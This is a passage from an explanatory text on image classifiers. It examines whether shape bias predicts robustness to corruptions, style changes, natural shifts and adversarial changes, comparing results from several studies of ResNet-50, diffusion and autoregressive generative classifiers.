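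A stronger test would use many new ambiguous drawings and similar drawings that have only one interpretation. Researchers could ask people what they see first, without suggesting an answer, and compare the share who say "duck" with the probability that a generative classifier assigns to "duck". If the two rose and fell together across the drawings, and the model assigned little probability to a second animal where people see only one, this would be much better evidence that the same pictures are ambiguous for both the model and people.

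## What human-like choices show about robustness

A model can withstand one kind of change to its images and fail under another, so a claim that shape-biased models are "more robust" has to name the change. Research on image classifiers mostly deals with three kinds:

- *Corruptions* degrade the image, as noise, blur or strong JPEG compression do. A standard test, ImageNet-C, applies 19 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths.
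- *Natural shifts* arise without anyone damaging the image. After training on ordinary photographs, a model may meet drawings and toys (ImageNet-R), unusually difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) or tissue slides from a new hospital.
- *Adversarial changes* are tiny alterations designed to make a model fail.

People name objects by shape and recognise them under many distortions. Noise and changes of style often disrupt surface patterns more than outlines, so a model that relies on shape should still have a usable cue when the texture is unreliable. By this argument, raising a model's shape bias should make it more robust.

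Each step can fail. A model can come to prefer shape without recognising shapes any better, as Kim and colleagues found with adversarial training. Some image changes also damage or disguise the shape itself, as when blur softens outlines or rotation shows them at an unfamiliar angle. Whatever raised a model's shape bias may also have made it more robust for a different reason.

### Stylised training

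The title of the 2019 elephant-and-cat paper by Geirhos and colleagues ends with the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Their main evidence was that the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet classified most kinds of distorted images more accurately than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) retested this network as one of 48 ResNet-50 models in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. They ran every test on the same system and prepared all images the same way, because small technical differences can shift the scores. The table shows nine of the models. "Share kept" is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by accuracy on ordinary photographs.

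| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | Corruptions | Share kept | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 54% | 18.4% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 66% | 12.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | about a third | 74.6% | 46.9% | 63% | 22.5% |
| The same, then ordinary images again | about 20% | 76.7% | 43.6% | 57% | 21.2% |
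| PixMix (photographs mixed with abstract pictures) | 26% | 78.1% | 53.0% | 68% | 23.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (several automatic alterations) | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 79% | 40.4% |
| Modern training recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 62% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial, mild | 45% | 72.0% | 38.8% | 54% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, strong | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 53% | 52.6% |

The network trained only on stylised images kept more of its accuracy under corruption than the ordinary network, but it started from a much lower level and was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave a clearer benefit.

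Of the three networks trained on stylised images, only the one with a final round of training on ordinary photographs was more accurate on such photographs than the original network. By then its shape bias had fallen back to about 20%, so a raised shape bias cannot explain this gain or the small lead the network kept on corrupted images.

Stylised training makes texture useless as a clue to the class and exposes the network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces. In 2021, Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and others separated these effects by training networks on images that kept shape but suppressed texture. This increased shape bias but not robustness to common corruptions, which suggests that stylised training improves robustness through the variety of styles rather than through shape bias.

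Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, consider this experiment too limited because it represented shape only by edges, which may not help when something partly hides the object. They add that it covered few distortions, of which only frost is common in nature. Still, the experiment raised shape bias without improving robustness, which is enough to refute the claim that a higher shape bias always helps.

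### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether shape bias predicts robustness across many kinds of training. They used only ResNet-50 models, because architecture can affect shape bias and robustness separately, and excluded any trained on images from outside ImageNet. The models differed in their training objective, their training recipe and how their developers had altered the training images.

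The tests fell into four groups: ordinary photographs; corrupted images and ImageNet-A; drawings, paintings and other changes of style; and adversarial changes. For each group, Gavrikov and Keuper calculated the Spearman correlation between shape bias and accuracy, which compares how the models rank on the two measures.

Across all 48 models, higher shape bias correlated strongly with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among the 33 models without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with higher accuracy on images with changed styles, but not significantly with accuracy on corrupted or adversarially changed images. It makes sense that shape bias would help with changes of style, because a sketch of an elephant keeps the animal's shape but not the texture of its skin.

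Across individual models, shape bias is only loosely linked to robustness to corruptions. PixMix kept 68% of its accuracy on corrupted images with a shape bias of 26%, while the network trained only on stylised images kept 66% with a shape bias of 81%. The modern recipe had the lowest shape bias in the table and still beat every stylised network on corrupted images. A high shape bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness to corruptions, although the model that did best on them, DeepAugment with AugMix, also had a fairly high shape bias.

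The 15 adversarially trained networks behaved differently. As the training attacks became stronger, shape bias rose from 21% to 72%. Accuracy on adversarially changed images rose at first and then fell, peaking at a shape bias of around 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance between shape and texture may be best for this kind of robustness.

The later fall has a simpler explanation, which is that strong adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The mildly trained network in the table kept 92% of that accuracy under attack, and the strongly trained one kept 96%. The test used a weak attack because stronger ones would have defeated the ordinary networks completely, but a weak attack reveals little of the strongly trained network's advantage.

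Shape bias does not appear to cause the adversarial robustness either. The network trained only on stylised images had the highest shape bias in the table, yet it was the most vulnerable to adversarial changes. Adversarial training did not improve robustness to corruptions. The network with strong adversarial training kept 53% of its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C, almost the same share as the ordinary network, although its shape bias was 51 points higher.

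Other human-like traits were no better as general predictors. People can hardly recognise a photograph from its finest details alone, but networks with a slight ability to do so were generally more accurate on everything except adversarial changes. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that these networks may be exploiting quirks of the datasets. They also tested the width of the frequency channel that Subramanian and colleagues had measured in people and networks. Networks with a narrower, more human-like channel were more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images but less robust to adversarial changes.

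The adversarially trained networks in the study shared nearly all their other training settings, which may make their trends look more consistent than they are. Because the study used ResNet-50 models trained only on ImageNet, its results cannot show how shape bias affects a text-to-image generator. They do, however, rule out the claim that shape bias predicts robustness regardless of how a model acquired it.

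### Gains on style and losses on noise

Golpayegani and colleagues trained 39 ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes, altering the training images in a different way for each model. The alterations included noise, blur, simulated weather, brightness changes and geometric distortions. They tested the models on the model-vs-human benchmark, which they divided into five style sets, such as sketches, and twelve noise sets of distorted photographs.

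As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the style sets and fell on the noise sets. The researchers show these trends as fitted curves without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. The rise on the style sets is also partly due to overlap between the measures, because these sets include the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. A network that switches from texture to shape on these images scores higher on both shape bias and style-set accuracy, even if it recognises sketches no better than before.

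The fall on the noise sets is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the definition of shape bias. It also differs from the result of Geirhos and colleagues, who found that training on stylised images improved accuracy on most distortions. The two results are compatible if the effect on robustness depends on how the training images change rather than on the resulting shape bias.

Some alterations improved accuracy on every group of images:

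| Alteration of the training images | Ordinary photographs | Noise sets | Style sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Stretching parts of the image along a grid | 94.9% | 48.7% | 29.3% |
| Moving the image sideways | 92.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
| Rotation | 93.8% | 46.3% | 30.7% |

The altered collections contained twice as many images as the original one, so part of these gains may come from longer training. But extra images did not always help, since adding images with a wavy distortion lowered average accuracy on the benchmark by 3.5 points. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that researchers who want robustness should aim for it directly instead of trying to raise shape bias.

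### Accurate models and human-like models

Among much larger models, high accuracy and human-like errors also do not always occur together. In the 2023 comparison by Jaini and colleagues, some models are very accurate on the benchmark's altered images but do not fail on the same images as people, while others are less accurate but make errors more like those of people.

| Model | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
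|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Noisy Student | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million additional images, is 12 points more accurate than Imagen, but its error consistency with humans is little more than half of Imagen's. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but its errors are more like human errors.

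Imagen and Stable Diffusion come close to the human average accuracy of 0.72, which is impressive because neither was trained to classify. But this accuracy does not depend on a human-like shape bias, since CLIP with 80 texts per label is as accurate as Imagen and has a shape bias of 57%. Four discriminative models in the comparison are more accurate than people.

Parti is the clearest counterexample. Its shape bias is 71 points higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-50, but its OOD accuracy is only two points higher. Even this lead may come from the cue-conflict images, which are one of the benchmark's 17 sets. The ResNet-50 gave the shape label for about 18% of them. If Parti did so as often as Stable Diffusion (72.5%), this set alone would raise its average by about three points relative to the ResNet-50's, and Parti would be slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on the other 16.

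The comparison is somewhat unfair to Parti, because the ResNet-50 was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and Parti was not. But it shows that a model can have a shape bias in the human range and still have ordinary accuracy on altered images.

A model that is more accurate than people must disagree with them on some images, and the more accurate it becomes, the less it can agree with them overall. Suppose people are right on 72 of 100 images and a model is right on 83. Even if those 83 include all 72 that people recognise, the model is also right on 11 images that people get wrong. A perfect copy of human behaviour would get only 72 right, because it would repeat every human error. For classifying blurred or noisy pictures, the model with 83 is the better choice.

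This alone does not explain Noisy Student's low error consistency. Given its accuracy and that of people, error consistency could reach about 0.69 on a single set of images, but it is 0.17. The limit can be lower in individual conditions, where accuracy may differ more. Still, Noisy Student probably also fails on many images that people recognise easily.

### Rotated and high-pass images

An overall average can hide specific weaknesses. All three generators, for example, perform poorly on rotated images. A shape bias helps little here, because rotation changes only the orientation of an object's outline and surface. Upright objects are probably far more common in the generators' training images than sideways or upside-down ones, so a model can learn an object's shape in one position without learning to recognise it in others.

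Of the three generators, Imagen is the most shape-biased but performs worst on high-pass filtered images. This is a more surprising weakness for a shape-biased model, because the filtered images keep thin outlines that people can still use.

Jaini and colleagues suspect that the weights in Imagen's classification method are responsible, because they favour low noise levels. It is not obvious why this should hurt, since fine detail is easiest to see when there is little noise. Imagen's small input is another possible cause. If so, the lack of fine detail that may raise Imagen's shape bias also makes it less robust to this change.

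### Direct tests of natural shifts

Shape bias is therefore a poor substitute for measuring robustness, but generative classifiers may still be robust for other reasons. Li and colleagues argue that these classifiers avoid shortcuts, and they tested this on five real datasets. In each, some feature that helps in training becomes unreliable in testing.

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, but very few of the training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a clue. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images that differ by region and date. CivilComments, the only text collection, contains the online comments used in the toxicity experiments.

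For Camelyon17, the table gives accuracy on the new hospital's slides. For the other datasets, it gives accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group, such as birds in front of the wrong background. The researchers also tested three methods designed to stop discriminative classifiers from using shortcuts, and the middle column shows the best result of the three.

| Collection | Standard discriminative training | Best method against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
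|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers, which were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text, were best on all five. The researchers trained every classifier from scratch, so web-scale training data cannot explain the results. They also chose among versions of each model without looking at the shifted test data, as a developer who can't foresee the shift would have to.

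The generative classifier's advantage over standard training ranged from 47 points on Waterbirds to eight on FMoW and CivilComments. On CelebA, a simple method that balances the classes did almost as well as the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was more robust but less accurate on ordinary test data, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for standard training.

Li and colleagues also tested for *effective robustness*. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar data, and a model has effective robustness if it does better on unfamiliar data than this trend predicts. The generative classifiers did so on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend as the discriminative models. The large gain on Waterbirds came with a gain on familiar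 images, from 88.8% to 96.8%, so it does not show a special resistance to distribution shift.

The diffusion models' gains might also have come from their size or from outside data. They had 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets gave little or no improvement. The diffusion models also worked on images compressed by a network already trained on other images. Replacing that network with a simple mathematical compression lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 79.4% to 61.7%. The lower figure is still far above standard training, but the drop suggests that outside data contributed to the largest gain. On Camelyon17, the simple compression did slightly better.

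These tests support the idea that a generative classifier can depend less on a shortcut, such as the background. None of them measured shape bias, so they do not show that the classifier does so by recognising shape.

### Generative classifiers with the same training data

In 2026, Sudakov and colleagues compared autoregressive, diffusion and discriminative models of similar size, all trained on ImageNet at the same image size. This removes two of the main confounders in the earlier comparison of Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti with classifiers.

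Their own classifier uses RandAR, an autoregressive model that can predict an image's tokens in any order. Before each token, the model receives a marker for the position it has to fill. For a given order, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to log p(x | y, order), as in any autoregressive model. The classifier repeats this for K random orders, using the same orders for every label, and averages the results:

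score(y) = (1 / K) × Σ log p(x | y, order)

The model chooses the label with the highest score. With K = 20, it needs 20 passes per label, while a diffusion classifier typically needs 100 to 250.

The score averages logarithms rather than the probabilities themselves, which makes a real difference. Suppose two orders give these log-probabilities:

| Label | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average of the logarithms | Logarithm of the average probability |
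|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | −100 | −110 | −105.0 | −100.7 |
| "dog" | −103 | −104 | −103.5 | −103.4 |

Averaging the logarithms gives "dog", the label with more even support. Averaging the probabilities gives "cat", because a difference of 10 between logarithms corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, so a single order almost entirely determines the result. Although the average of the logarithms is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, this method classified 81.3% of ordinary photographs correctly in the larger of the main RandAR models, compared with 76.0% for averaging the probabilities. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that averaging the logarithms also works better because the model learned by maximising this lower bound.

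Averaging helped most with changes of style. In a first experiment, averaging over 20 random orders instead of using one raised accuracy from 35.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-R and from 28.9% to 40.9% on a collection of sketches. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 14.6%, still below the 17.4% of a model that always worked row by row.

The main comparison used a slightly improved version of the model. These are the results for models of the smaller size:

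| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised (discriminative) | 80.3% | 40.9% | 16.6% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| DINOv2 (discriminative) | 81.9% | 47.6% | 36.3% | 49.7% | 73.6% |
| DiT (diffusion) | 77.1% | 39.3% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 64.2% |
| VAR (autoregressive, coarse to fine) | 65.6% | 25.5% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 39.0% |
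| RandAR, row by row | 70.1% | 35.1% | 17.4% | 47.6% | 58.8% |
| RandAR, 20 random orders | 78.0% | 46.3% | 14.5% | 58.9% | 68.7% |

The figures for ordinary and corrupted photographs come from samples of 2,000 images, so differences of two or three points between models may be due to chance.

When trained on the same images, the diffusion classifier was less accurate than the supervised vision transformer in every column. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, noise and compression is no evidence that diffusion makes a classifier more robust in general. Much of the success of Imagen and Stable Diffusion in 2023 may therefore come from their larger and more varied training data.

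RandAR with 20 orders did better than the diffusion classifier throughout. At the larger size, it also beat DINOv2 on ImageNet-R (53.0% to 48.6%) and Gaussian noise (65.2% to 50.0%). But on ImageNet-A it reached only 23.3%, while DINOv2 reached 34.5%. A model can therefore be robust to drawings and toys without being robust to difficult photographs, even though both are natural shifts. Gavrikov and Keuper found a similar split among their ResNet-50 models: only the strongly texture-biased ones improved markedly on ImageNet-A.

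VAR, also a generative classifier, was the least accurate in every column. Noise reduced its accuracy to 13.7%. Its tokens may be part of the reason, because Chen and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance changed most of them. Their remedy, averaging over several slightly altered copies of the image, made little difference here. With it, accuracy under noise was 16.1% for the smaller model and 5.1% for the larger one. Generative classifiers are therefore not always robust, even to corruptions that leave an object's shape clearly visible to people.

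Sudakov and colleagues also repeated three of the tests Li and colleagues had used, with mixed results. On CelebA, a diffusion classifier scored about 60% on the worst group, compared with about 35% for standard discriminative training. But on Camelyon17, the smaller diffusion classifier scored 58.6% and standard training 58.1%, so the earlier 12-point advantage disappeared. RandAR with random orders scored 78.3%.

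The size of the generative classifiers' advantage also depends on the discriminative model they are compared with. Sudakov and colleagues used vision transformers, which scored about 14% on FMoW, roughly half the score of their generative classifiers. Li and colleagues' ResNets had scored 27.5% on the same dataset, about the same as Sudakov and colleagues' generative classifiers. Comparing the two studies directly is risky because their procedures differ, but a weak discriminative baseline can make generative classification look more robust than it is.

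### Adversarial changes

Ordinary image classifiers are highly vulnerable to adversarial changes. Even the weak attack in Gavrikov and Keuper's study lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 18.4%. The most resistant networks in that study had all undergone adversarial training, which usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs to some extent.

Generative classification may also protect against adversarial changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 to 2024 in which generative classifiers, including diffusion models, were more resistant to such changes. Some of this work concerns certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. A diffusion classifier averages over many noisy copies of an image, so a small alteration is less likely to change the answer. The random noise also makes the classifier harder to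 test, since an attack may fail only because it was too weak.

Jaini and colleagues did not test adversarial changes, so their error consistency figures give no information about them. People and models can fail on the same blurred photographs while only the models fail on alterations too small for people to notice. Resistance to adversarial changes also does not reliably extend to other changes. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it does not carry over to natural shifts, and in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison it was unrelated to accuracy on most other tests.
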